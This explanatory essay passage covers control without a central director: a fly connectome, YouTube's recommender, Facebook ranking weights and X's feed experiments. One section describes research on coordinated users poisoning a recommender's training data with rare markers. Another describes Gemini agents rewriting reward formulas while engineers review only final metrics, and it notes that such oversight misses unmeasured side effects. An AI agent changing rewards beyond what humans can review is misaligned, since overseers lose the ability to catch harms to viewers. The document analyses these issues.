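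Zhou and colleagues admit that many theories still contain a kind of homunculus, something like an economist inside the brain who weighs the costs and benefits of making an effort. By contrast, *The Central Executive System*, a philosophical paper, argues that newer research has answered the criticisms that Dennett, the psychologist Alan Allport and others made of work on executive functioning. The two assessments are easier to reconcile if one accepts that there can be good evidence that control systems exist even while the explanation of how they work is full of gaps.

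The review also describes a heterarchy. Unlike a hierarchy, where the same parts stay on top, a heterarchy has groups of regions that form and dissolve as the task changes, with signals traveling up, down and sideways at the same time. Which region seems to lead can depend on where a scientist starts tracing the loop of signals. The Stroop model is a little like this, because conflict raises attention and attention lowers conflict. A heterarchy can still contain a temporary hierarchy, so finding one region in charge during one task doesn't show that it is always in charge.

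### The wiring of a fly

Brain scans show which regions are active, but not every connection through which one neuron could affect another. Researchers can now map most of this wiring in an animal as complex as a fruit fly. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain and ventral nerve cord of one adult female fly. The ventral nerve cord corresponds roughly to a spinal cord, and a connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses, or contacts, between them. The team cut the tissue into 7,010 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and used software to trace the cells. Correcting the software's mistakes took 155 people about three and a half years.

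The fly has about 160,000 neurons, around 140,000 of them in the brain. To compare billions of possible pathways, Bates and colleagues calculated how much influence each neuron could have on every other. They simulated how a steady signal in a source neuron spreads through the network. The weight of each connection is its share of the receiving neuron's incoming synapses. If A supplies 20 of B's 100 synapses and B supplies 10 of C's 100, a signal of 1 in A becomes 0.2 in B and 0.02 in C, ignoring other routes. They then took the logarithm of the final response and added a constant so that no score was negative. Each extra step multiplies the signal by a fraction, which lowers the logarithm by a roughly similar amount, so the score works as a measure of distance through the network.

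The neurons that drive muscles, glands and internal organs generally receive their strongest influence from sensors in the same part of the body. For example, sensors in the fly's throat strongly influence the neurons that move the throat, and those movements change what the sensors detect, forming a local feedback loop. Weaker connections from the crop, where the fly stores food, might slow its feeding if the crop fills too quickly.

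Longer pathways between the brain and the cord coordinate these loops. Bates and colleagues sorted the neurons in these pathways into groups linked with activities such as walking, feeding and escaping. One pathway appears to extend the legs when the fly is about to land, and another could stop the extension when a leg touches something. Some groups can recruit or suppress others. For instance, a touch that signals danger could stiffen the legs and suppress walking. The researchers compare this to a design in robotics called subsumption architecture, in which semi-independent modules run simple behaviours and higher modules can take over lower ones.

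Bates and colleagues divided the nervous system into 13 networks, ten of which had above-median influence on at least one group of output neurons. Two of the other three were the network around the central complex, which handles navigation, and the olfactory network, which includes most of the mushroom body, a centre for learning. They infer that these regions supervise some actions but are "not essential for action" in general.

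"Supervise" is an accurate word for what the central complex and mushroom body do. The central complex keeps an estimate of the fly's heading and compares it with an internal goal direction. The new map suggests that the neurons making this comparison connect to neurons that steer flight, so the fly can correct its course when the two directions differ, much as an engineer's controller would. The mushroom body may work by suppressing other neurons. For example, an odour that the fly has learned to associate with safety could inhibit a neuron that makes it walk backwards from a threat.

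But the influence scores can't show how important a supervisor is. A score mostly reflects distance, so a region that acts through many intermediaries will score low even when much depends on it. The claim that supervisors are inessential therefore relies more on earlier experiments, in which disrupting these circuits had limited and specific effects.

As Bates and colleagues acknowledge, the map also shows possible pathways rather than working ones. The scores don't distinguish excitation from inhibition, and the researchers have identified both neurons for only 18 per cent of the detected synapses. They already knew the functions of just 9.3 per cent of the neurons running between brain and cord, and inferred likely roles for the others from their connections. The map also covers only one fly, which the team chose after she turned right 70 per cent of the time in a test, more than nearly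 all her peers.

The fly is good evidence that a nervous system can spread much of its control through local loops without giving up supervision. Some of this probably applies to humans, since vertebrates also have local feedback loops in the spinal cord and brainstem. The fly is much weaker evidence about the prefrontal cortex. A person who hears the instruction "name the ink, ignore the word" once can follow that arbitrary rule for the next half hour. Nothing in the fly's wiring shows how a human brain does this, or whether it needs a more central controller.

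### No homunculus, but some hierarchy

A hierarchy can exist without a homunculus, because it only requires that some parts can direct or override others. Those parts can be as simple as the task unit in the Stroop model. Brains seem to have partial hierarchies of this kind, which may change with the task. The models of harvester ant foraging contain nothing comparable, so the ant colony is a better example than the brain of a system with nobody in charge.

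No single part of the brain sets all its goals. Some evolved by natural selection, such as getting food and avoiding injury. Others come from learning or from other people, as when an experimenter asks a volunteer to name colours. The volunteer can refuse. The whole person, rather than any one brain region, accepts or rejects a goal, even if some regions contribute much more to this than others.

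Specialised regions have the best claim to control when they steer. They can bias what the rest of the brain does, and in the fly they probably correct the animal's flight by comparing its direction with a goal direction. There is no evidence that any single region can put the whole brain into every one of its normal states. The person as a whole has a wider range, since she can choose to read the word instead of naming the ink colour. An outsider can also steer her, sometimes without her noticing. An experimenter can increase her attention to colour by showing mismatched words more often, without asking her to concentrate.

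People can stop many of their actions, but not always in time. In the stop-signal task, they fail if they detect the stop tone or select the stopping response too late. They often begin to correct an error while they are still making it. In one experiment that Botvinick and colleagues describe, when volunteers responded with the wrong hand, muscle recordings showed that the correct hand started to respond before the wrong one had finished. People cannot switch off their own brains by deciding to, though an anaesthetist can make them unconscious within minutes.

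Even the person doing a task can't always know how much attention it will need before she tries it. In the Stroop task, people suffer more interference on the first trial or two of a block than later on. An experimenter can predict that a person will usually be slower when a word names a different color from its ink, and more careful after a mistake, but can't predict which word she will get wrong.

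## YouTube's recommendation system

YouTube, Google's video site, recommends videos on its home page and next to whatever a viewer is watching. The 2021 paper used it as the main example of a system that no user controls and that has no inner director. But unlike ants and brains, YouTube was built by people, who have published descriptions of much of what they built.

### From a view to a recommendation

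YouTube's recommendations start with a log of what viewers do. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described how two neural networks, programs that tune a large set of internal numbers on past examples, turned this log into recommendations. The first used a viewer's history to pick a few hundred candidate videos, and the second ranked them. A 2021 summary with the same title explains that so few viewers rate videos that the engineers had to infer satisfaction from behaviour, evidence that engineers call implicit feedback. It is plentiful but noisy, since someone who lets a dull video run while cooking may leave much the same record as someone who enjoys it.

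YouTube still selects candidate videos first and ranks them later, but much of the selection now works differently. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) explain how they adapted Gemini, Google's large language model, to select candidates. A language model predicts the next token, or piece of text. PLUM identifies each video by a series of tokens, called a Semantic ID, so the model can predict a viewer's next video much as it would predict the next word.

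To make an ID, a program turns the video's content into a list of numbers and finds the closest entry in a codebook. It subtracts that entry, finds the entry closest to the remainder in another codebook, and so on. Suppose a single number, 7.3, described a video. If the first codebook held 0, 5 and 10, the closest entry would be 5, leaving 2.3. If the next held −2, 0 and 2, the closest would be 2, and the ID would be "5, 2". A video at 4.9 would get "5, 0", so similar videos tend to share their first tokens. The engineers also train this program to give similar IDs to videos that people often watch together.

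The model then trains on viewing histories, which include how long each person watched and what fraction of the video that was. In the last stage of training, it learns to predict which video a viewer clicked, by reducing this quantity:

loss = −Σ r · log P(token)

P(token) is the probability the model gave each token in the clicked video's ID, based on the viewer's history and the tokens before it. The engineers define r, the reward for that click. If an ID has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is 2.3 when r is 1 and 4.6 when r is 2, so a more valuable click has more influence on the model. In practice, He and colleagues save computing time by sampling valuable clicks more often and weighting every sampled click equally, which has a similar effect on average.

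When someone opens YouTube, the model generates several likely video IDs token by token, and a separate model ranks the matching videos together with candidates from other sources. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), the 2016 ranker was designed to maximise watch time per showing, because ranking by clicks would favour videos with misleading titles. For example, a video that 10 per cent of people click on and watch for one minute averages 6 seconds per showing. One that only 4 per cent click on but watch for five minutes averages 12 seconds, so it ranks higher.

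The ranker on YouTube's watch page now estimates longer-term value. Its designers can build a reward from signals that include watch time, survey answers and whether people come back, according to *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

Finally, YouTube keeps retraining the models. The version of PLUM that He and colleagues tested trained every day on about 250 million examples, a mixture of recent and older data. What people watch therefore affects what YouTube offers them later, which affects what they watch next.

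### How an early lead grows

A feedback loop like this can lead a site to show one video more than another that viewers like equally. Suppose a site shows videos A and B a total of 1,000 times a day, and viewers click on each video an average of 10 per cent of the times it is shown. On the first day each is shown 500 times, but by luck A gets 55 clicks and B gets 45. From then on, the site divides each day's showings in proportion to the square of each video's clicks the day before. To keep the example simple, assume that after the first day each video gets clicks on exactly 10 per cent of its showings.

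| Day | Showings of A | Showings of B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 599 | 401 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 692 | 308 | 69 | 31 |
| 4 | 832 | 168 | 83 | 17 |
| 5 | 960 | 40 | 96 | 4 |

On day 2, A's share of the showings is 55² / (55² + 45²), or 0.599. By day 5, A gets 24 times as many clicks as B, and anyone who looked only at the clicks would think A was a much better video. If B had been lucky on day 1 instead, it would have won by the same margin.

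The outcome depends heavily on the squaring. If the site divided showings in proportion to clicks, A would keep its 55 per cent and its lead would not grow. Real recommenders can favour popular items more than proportionally because their lists are short, and an item that just misses the last place gets no showings. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, found such a bias in a model that the streaming service Deezer uses to suggest songs for playlists. When they trained it on a public set of Spotify playlists, it recommended common songs about 1.8 times as often as their share of the playlists would suggest, and 10 per cent of artists received 80 per cent of the recommendations. The study covered a single round of training, so it shows a bias that could drive a feedback loop but does not show that the loop occurs.

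YouTube can weaken the loop by changing its models. PLUM can recommend a video that few people have seen, because it identifies videos largely by their content. Ruining He and colleagues counted how many different videos made up 95 per cent of each model's showings. PLUM's figure was 2.6 times that of the older model for long videos and 13 times for Shorts, YouTube's short videos.

### The same songs in eight worlds

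In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested popularity loops on real people by running the same small market several times. In their Music Lab experiment, 14,341 website visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Each of the others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

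Different songs became hits in different worlds. The researchers judged a song's quality by how often people downloaded it when they couldn't see the download counts. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest varied widely. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

Nobody could have reliably picked the winners by studying the songs, because the songs were the same in every world. But the researchers could make the results more unequal by listing the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them at random across the page. This also made the winners even harder to predict. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking that visitors saw. For many songs, the false ranking became true, though some of the best songs eventually recovered.

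Each world had only several hundred visitors, far fewer than YouTube, and everyone in a world saw the same counts. YouTube's recommendations are personal, so a video can be recommended widely to one group of viewers and not at all to another. Still, an operator may have a lot of power over how many views the most popular video gets, even if it can't predict which video that will be.

### What users can do together

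A single viewer has almost no influence on the whole system. If she watched 50 videos in a day and all of them became training examples, they would make up one five-millionth of PLUM's daily total. She has much more influence on her own recommendations, because the model's input includes roughly her last 100 views.

Larger numbers of users can have a visible effect, as Matias (2023) found on the discussion site Reddit in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*. Matias worked with the volunteer moderators of r/worldnews, a forum with over 14 million subscribers. Software detected new links to news sites that the moderators considered unreliable and randomly assigned each discussion to one of three groups. In the first group, readers saw a message encouraging them to check the article and post links to evidence. In the second, the message also suggested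 that they consider voting the article down. In the control group, readers saw no message.

Matias and the moderators worried that the messages would backfire, because Reddit's ranking algorithm might treat fact-checkers' additional comments as a sign of popularity and promote the article. The opposite seems to have happened. Across 1,104 discussions, both messages led to more links to evidence and lower vote scores. The fact-checking message also lowered an article's position by as many as 25 places on average when its effect was greatest, enough to push it off a front page that typically shows fewer than ten articles.

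This last result is tentative, because Matias's planned analysis found no clear effect on rank. The drop appeared only in a later, exploratory analysis that accounted for articles in the experiment competing for places. Strangely, the message that also mentioned voting had no detectable effect on rank. The readers weren't an organised group either. They responded to a message that moderators had let a researcher post, much as harvester ants responded when a researcher held back their nestmates.

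Moritz Hardt and colleagues developed a theory of deliberate collective action in 2023. A share α of users agree to change their data in the same way, and the platform trains its model on everyone's data. The group does best if it uses a pattern that is otherwise rare. In a simplified version of the argument, all the members add an unusual marker to their data and pair it with the outcome they want. The same marker appears in a share ξ of other people's data, always with a different outcome. A model that predicts the most common outcome for that marker will side with the group if

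α > (1 − α)ξ

If one in 1,000 other people's examples contains the marker, the group needs only about 0.1 per cent of users.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner applied this idea to Deezer's model. They imagined fans who each add the same new song to one playlist, hoping the model will recommend it to other listeners. The best method for a very small group was to put the song right after the least popular song in the playlist. Few other playlists contain that unpopular song, so the model has little evidence about what should follow it, and even one insertion can affect its recommendations.

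The measure of success was amplification, the share of test playlists that receive the song as a recommendation divided by the share of playlists that the fans changed. An amplification of 1 means the song is recommended in proportion to the fans' numbers.

| Playlists changed | Amplification, song placed at random | Amplification, song placed after the rarest song | Test playlists that receive the song with the second method |
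|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

The fans need to know which songs are rare, but they can estimate this from the play counts on Spotify's website. Using these estimates, a group with 1 per cent of the playlists got over 85 per cent of the effect it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1 per cent got about half. The model's recommendations for other listeners hardly got worse, so a platform might have little reason to intervene. But popular artists could use the same trick.

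The researchers ran the study on their own computers, where no company was trying to detect or undo the changes. On a site with a billion viewers, 0.02 per cent would be 200,000 people. That many fans might coordinate to promote a music video, but this would change one outcome, not the recommender's goal. The 2021 claim is therefore right about individual users and roughly right about the system's overall behaviour, but too strong if it means users can never bring about a particular result.

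### Who chooses the goal

Google chooses what its recommender should increase, and this choice can decide which model looks better. In the comparison by He and colleagues, people clicked on PLUM's long videos 1.42 times as often per showing as on the older model's, but watched for 0.72 times as long per view. Multiplying the two gives about 1.02, so the models are almost level on watch time per showing, the 2016 measure, while PLUM is far ahead on clicks.

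Google has now handed part of this work to AI agents. Wang and colleagues describe the task as a search for the best configuration of the ranking system:

Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

- Φ is the configuration, which includes the model's structure, its training method and its reward.
- θ*(Φ) is the ranking model that results from training with that configuration.
- M stands for the company's main business metrics, which it measures on live users.
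- G(Φ) ≤ C keeps costs such as training within a limit.

One agent, running on Gemini, searches YouTube's logs for patterns, such as whether shared videos also get more watch time. It uses what it finds to write new reward formulas, then trains models on them. Once a day, a second agent decides which of these models to test on real viewers. Human engineers only have to supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. In one case, the agents added a factor to the reward formula that reflects whether a viewer is actively engaging with the site. The new formula raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 per cent and a metric for one part of the site by 0.17 per cent. Wang and colleagues do not name either metric.

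People at Google still set the goal by choosing M, which the agents try to increase. But software now writes part of the reward that the ranking model trains on. An engineer who sees a metric rise by 0.05 per cent knows that the new formula worked by that measure, but may not know what else it did to viewers. The agents' instructions limit how far certain other metrics may move, but this helps only with side effects that someone thought to measure. There is also much more to review, since Wang and colleagues report about 100 experiments a week with the agents, up from between one and about ten under the old workflow.

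### Fresh videos and borderline ones

Google can enforce some rules on its recommender without exception. In *Vectorizing the Trie*, Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026) describe restricting a model similar to PLUM to videos from the last seven days, about 20 million videos. As the model builds an ID, their program rules out every token that cannot lead to a permitted video. In the earlier example, if "5, 2" were permitted and "5, 0" were not, the model would have to choose 2 after 5, however high a probability it gave 0.

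Google used this model as an additional source of candidates for a feed of short videos. All of the model's suggestions obeyed the rule, and views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1 per cent. Google controlled what this source offered but had much less effect on what people watched, because the feed had other sources and viewers made their own choices.

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting phony miracle cures or claiming the earth is flat. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still search for them. Whether a video is harmful is a matter of judgement, so YouTube had human evaluators assess a sample and used their assessments to train software to find similar videos. That December, the company said that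 watch time from recommendations of such content had fallen by an average of 70 per cent in the United States, not counting channels to which viewers subscribed.

Outsiders couldn't check this figure directly, because YouTube decided which videos counted. Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid published their own measurement in 2020. Over about 15 months they collected some eight million recommendations that YouTube showed alongside videos from more than a thousand popular news and information channels, and used a classifier to estimate how many promoted conspiracy theories. The number fell sharply in early 2019 and later rose again, but ended roughly 40 per cent lower than before the change. This doesn't contradict YouTube's figure, since the researchers counted recommendations rather than watch time, looked only at conspiracy theories and did not log in as real viewers. Both measurements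 suggest that YouTube could substantially change what its system recommended, though less precisely than with upload dates.

YouTube's control over recommendations does not give it full control over what people watch. Cody Buntain and colleagues (2021) studied links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit around the time of the announcement. People gradually shared fewer of the conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending, but on Reddit they shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels overall. Metzler and Garcia (2023), in *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, review research on far-right videos, which overlap only partly with the borderline ones. Only about one in 100,000 people who started with moderate content later moved to far-right content, and most viewers who moved to far-right videos came from outside YouTube. If these findings are right, much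 of that audience would remain even if YouTube had perfect control over its recommendations.

### Stopping it and seeing ahead

Google can switch off recommendations, and viewers can do so for themselves. Since August 2023, people who turn off their watch history and have little history stored have seen almost no recommendations on their home page. Turning off watch history doesn't affect what anyone else sees.

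Stopping a harmful change in time is harder, because Google first has to notice the harm. The agents' daily review can end an experiment that is going badly, but Wang and colleagues say that evidence about viewers' satisfaction takes days or weeks to arrive, so Google, like Wiener's factory owner, may learn too late that it should have stopped the change.

The system is fairly good at predicting what one person will do next. In a test by He and colleagues, a model trained on a week of data picked ten videos from a catalogue of billions, and the video the viewer watched next was among them 28 per cent of the time. Predicting how a change to the recommender will affect YouTube as a whole is much harder, so Google tries changes on some of its viewers first. These trials can miss effects that appear only when everyone gets the change. If a change ranks longer videos higher, for example, creators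 may start making them, but they have little reason to while only a small fraction of their audience is in the trial.

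## Facebook and X when the owner changes the ranking

On Facebook, publishers and political parties changed what they posted after the company changed its ranking. The News Feed, the stream of posts that people see when they open the site, once ran in chronological order. Software now scores every post for each user and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly with friends and family, over videos and articles that people only watch or read. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

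Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that the company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, for reasons staff never worked out, and they feared that people would eventually leave.

Facebook measured its success in points, with 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The company had some evidence for these weights. KVIA, a Texas television station, reported that Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful.

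The change largely worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

The side effects were worse. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list about white people had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent. These complaints are weak evidence on their own, because Peretti had lost traffic and politicians may like having someone else to blame. But Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was giving angry voices more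 reach, and many users told the company in surveys that their feeds had got worse.

### One weight, two posts

Facebook could change what its ranking favoured by changing the weight of an emoji reaction. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook began counting each reaction as five likes in 2017, then cut this to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it reduced "angry" to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each.

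Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts. A holiday photo gets 150 likes, 10 "love" reactions and 2 significant comments. An attack on a politician gets 60 likes, 40 "angry" reactions and 2 significant comments. If a reaction is worth w points and a significant comment is always worth 30, the scores are:

photo = 150 + 10w + 60

attack = 60 + 40w + 60

The two scores are equal when w is 3. Above that the attack comes first, and below it the photo does.

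| Weights | Photo | Attack | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: each reaction 5 | 260 | 320 | Attack |
| 2018: each reaction 4 | 250 | 280 | Attack |
| 2020: each reaction 1.5 | 225 | 180 | Photo |
| September 2020: love 2, angry 0 | 230 | 120 | Photo |

The real system can use more than 10,000 signals to predict how each user will respond, so two people may see the same posts in a different order. The weight given to comments also affects the order. If the attack drew six significant comments instead of two, it would score 240 under the September 2020 weights and return to the top, even though those weights gave anger no points.

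The extra weight Facebook gave the "angry" emoji does not show that it set out to reward anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the extra weight applied to all five new emojis and that the harm was unintended. The click counts support this. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so with equal weights "love" contributed about 26 times as many points. The problem was that angry clicks were concentrated on the worst posts.

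### Three years to act on a warning

A Facebook employee had asked early on whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would fill the feed with controversial posts (Nieman Lab, 2021). In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. That July, staff proposed cutting the weight, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to do so worldwide. When it later set the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were just as active as before.

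So Facebook's leaders could have reduced some of this harm sooner but chose not to. In April 2020, a team proposed removing a boost for posts that the software predicted long chains of users would reshare. Facebook was already doing this for political and health content. Zuckerberg was willing to test a wider change, but according to the team's leader he would not launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", the metric he had chosen in 2018.

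In other cases, the controls didn't work as staff expected. Facebook's usual way to demote a bad post was to halve its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even after being halved, a score that high was more than enough to put a post at the top of a feed. Live videos could receive up to 600 times the usual weight, because Facebook wanted people to use the feature, and some low-quality ones went viral extremely fast.

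The complexity made such mistakes hard to spot. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal post by an employee mourning the loss of a tool that had helped staff understand why a given post ranked where it did.

### Breaking the glass

Facebook prepared stronger controls for the 2020 US presidential election. In September of that year, Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, said these "break-glass options" would "effectively throw a blanket" over some content (The Washington Times, 2020). The company eventually used 63 such measures. The public knows what 12 of them did, mostly from a leaked congressional memo that Dean Jackson helped write.

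One measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that the post broke the rules, so 70 per cent confidence that a post incited violence led to a 70 per cent cut. Other measures demoted publishers with low quality ratings and posts with keywords about voter fraud. Facebook also stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old, because its software had difficulty detecting whether new groups were political.

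Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, reports that Facebook ended the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and the proportional one in early December, then restored both after rioters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. It capped the weight on live video at 60 only after the riot. Guy Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice-president for integrity, writes in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company turned some measures off gradually as warning signs such as spikes in reported content subsided, and left many in place until the inauguration. The two accounts can both be true, because neither says that Facebook turned off every measure or kept them all on.

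The measures probably had a substantial effect. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used data from Meta, Facebook's parent company, to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. Untrustworthy outlets' share of these views was about 24 per cent lower between election day and early March. Other things also changed during those months, and Meta has not published the dates of most of its measures, so this figure is at best an estimate of their combined effect.

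Meta later made news of every kind less visible on Facebook. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers more than five million posts by 40 American news organisations. Average reactions to these posts fell by about 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, though the organisations posted as much as before. Over the same period, reactions rose by 78 per cent on 21 other pages, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League. When Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions to news increased, especially for low-quality outlets.

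The data count reactions, which are only a proxy for views, and end in mid-February 2025. The recovery also began around the 2024 election, which would have increased interest in news anyway. But a general loss of interest in Facebook cannot explain why the news pages declined while Walmart's page thrived. This is about as clear a case of steering as outsiders are likely to find. Meta could change how much news people saw far more reliably than it could change how they argued, since its managers had failed for years to foresee or correct the effects of their ranking weights on political argument.

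### A multiplier for one man

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that he had been angry because a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl got more views than his own. According to Platformer, engineers then changed the ranking to let Musk's posts bypass the usual filters and to multiply their scores by 1,000. Many users found their feeds full of his posts. Musk denied that his posts had been boosted above normal levels.

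If the report is right, the owner could push a chosen account to the top of millions of feeds within days. This takes far less skill than improving political debate, because a multiplier on one author's posts works regardless of how people respond.

It is much harder to tell how Musk's ownership affected the site as a whole. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) found that the weekly number of English-language posts containing hate speech was about 50 per cent higher after the purchase, while total posts rose by 8 per cent. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70 per cent. But the increase in hate speech began just before Musk took over. Most of the staff then left, X disbanded its safety advisory council and some users moved to other sites, so the researchers do not attribute the increase to any one policy. They also lost access to X's data while still collecting it,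 which made their later samples smaller.

### Seven weeks on X

X users can choose between two feeds. "Following" shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first, while "For you" uses an algorithm to reorder those posts and add others from accounts they don't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active users in the United States to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Because 76 per cent of them had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

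The table gives each effect in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on their old feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
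| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. The individual estimates are imprecise; the one for Trump, for instance, is compatible with anything from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The algorithm did not detectably change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

The researchers also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one. The share of liberal posts barely changed, and they remained about twice as common as conservative ones. The share of posts from news organisations changed much more, falling from 26.7 per cent in the chronological feed to 11.3 per cent in the algorithmic one, while posts from political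 activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

Switching the algorithm off may have done so little because users still follow the accounts they found while it was on. A user who sees an activist's posts in "For you" may decide to follow him, and his posts will then also appear in her chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm on. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The size of this difference is uncertain because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end of the experiment.

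Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press summary, overstates the findings by saying that the effects persist after people return to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues did not switch the same people to the algorithmic feed and then back. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older and better educated on average. The researchers could adjust for such differences, but they could not rule out that these people responded differently because of their temperament, such as a stronger desire for control.

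The experiment also doesn't show that Musk wanted this result, and it took place about a year before he endorsed Trump. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. The recorded feeds fit this explanation, since posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. If Quattrociocchi is right, the owner caused the shift in opinion without controlling it, because no one chose its direction.

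### The null result at Facebook

An earlier experiment seemed to show that feed algorithms don't affect political opinions. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved a random group of Facebook users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. These users spent less time on the site and saw quite different political content, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

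This matches the second column of the table above. The people in the Facebook study had used a ranked feed before it began, so they may already have followed pages and joined groups that the ranking had shown them. The study suggests that removing the algorithm for three months does not change people's politics, but it could not measure the effects of the years of ranking that came before.

Bagchi and colleagues raised a different problem, that the emergency measures came into force in the middle of the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 per cent smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the ranked feed contained unusually little untrustworthy content that autumn, this comparison overstates how well Facebook's normal algorithm limits such content.

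A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed was 59.1. If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent, it would otherwise have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, and the gap between the feeds would have been 22 per cent instead of 41. The true correction may well be smaller, because the measures overlapped with only a little over half of the experiment, but it may be larger if false claims surged after the election and hid part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

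Guess and colleagues stand by their results. The objection seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation, but it does much less to weaken the finding on attitudes. A ranked feed with more misinformation might have influenced people more, but Bagchi and colleagues did not measure anyone's opinions. Their most worrying point is that a company able to change its ranking during a study, without telling anyone, could make itself look better whenever it knew researchers were watching.

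### Harms that no weight explains

Twitter's own researchers had better access than any of these outsiders but still couldn't explain their system's behaviour. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the chronological one. In a study published in 2022, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of them at Twitter, used this group to measure how much the algorithm extended the reach of politicians' posts. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Britain, it increased the reach of Labour politicians' posts by 112 per cent and Conservatives' by 176 per cent.

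Huszár and colleagues could not identify the cause of the gap. The model may have favoured some feature of right-wing posts, or users may have responded to those posts more. Twitter could presumably have reduced the gap anyway by giving one side's posts a lower weight, but that would have meant openly favouring a party and guessing what else would change.

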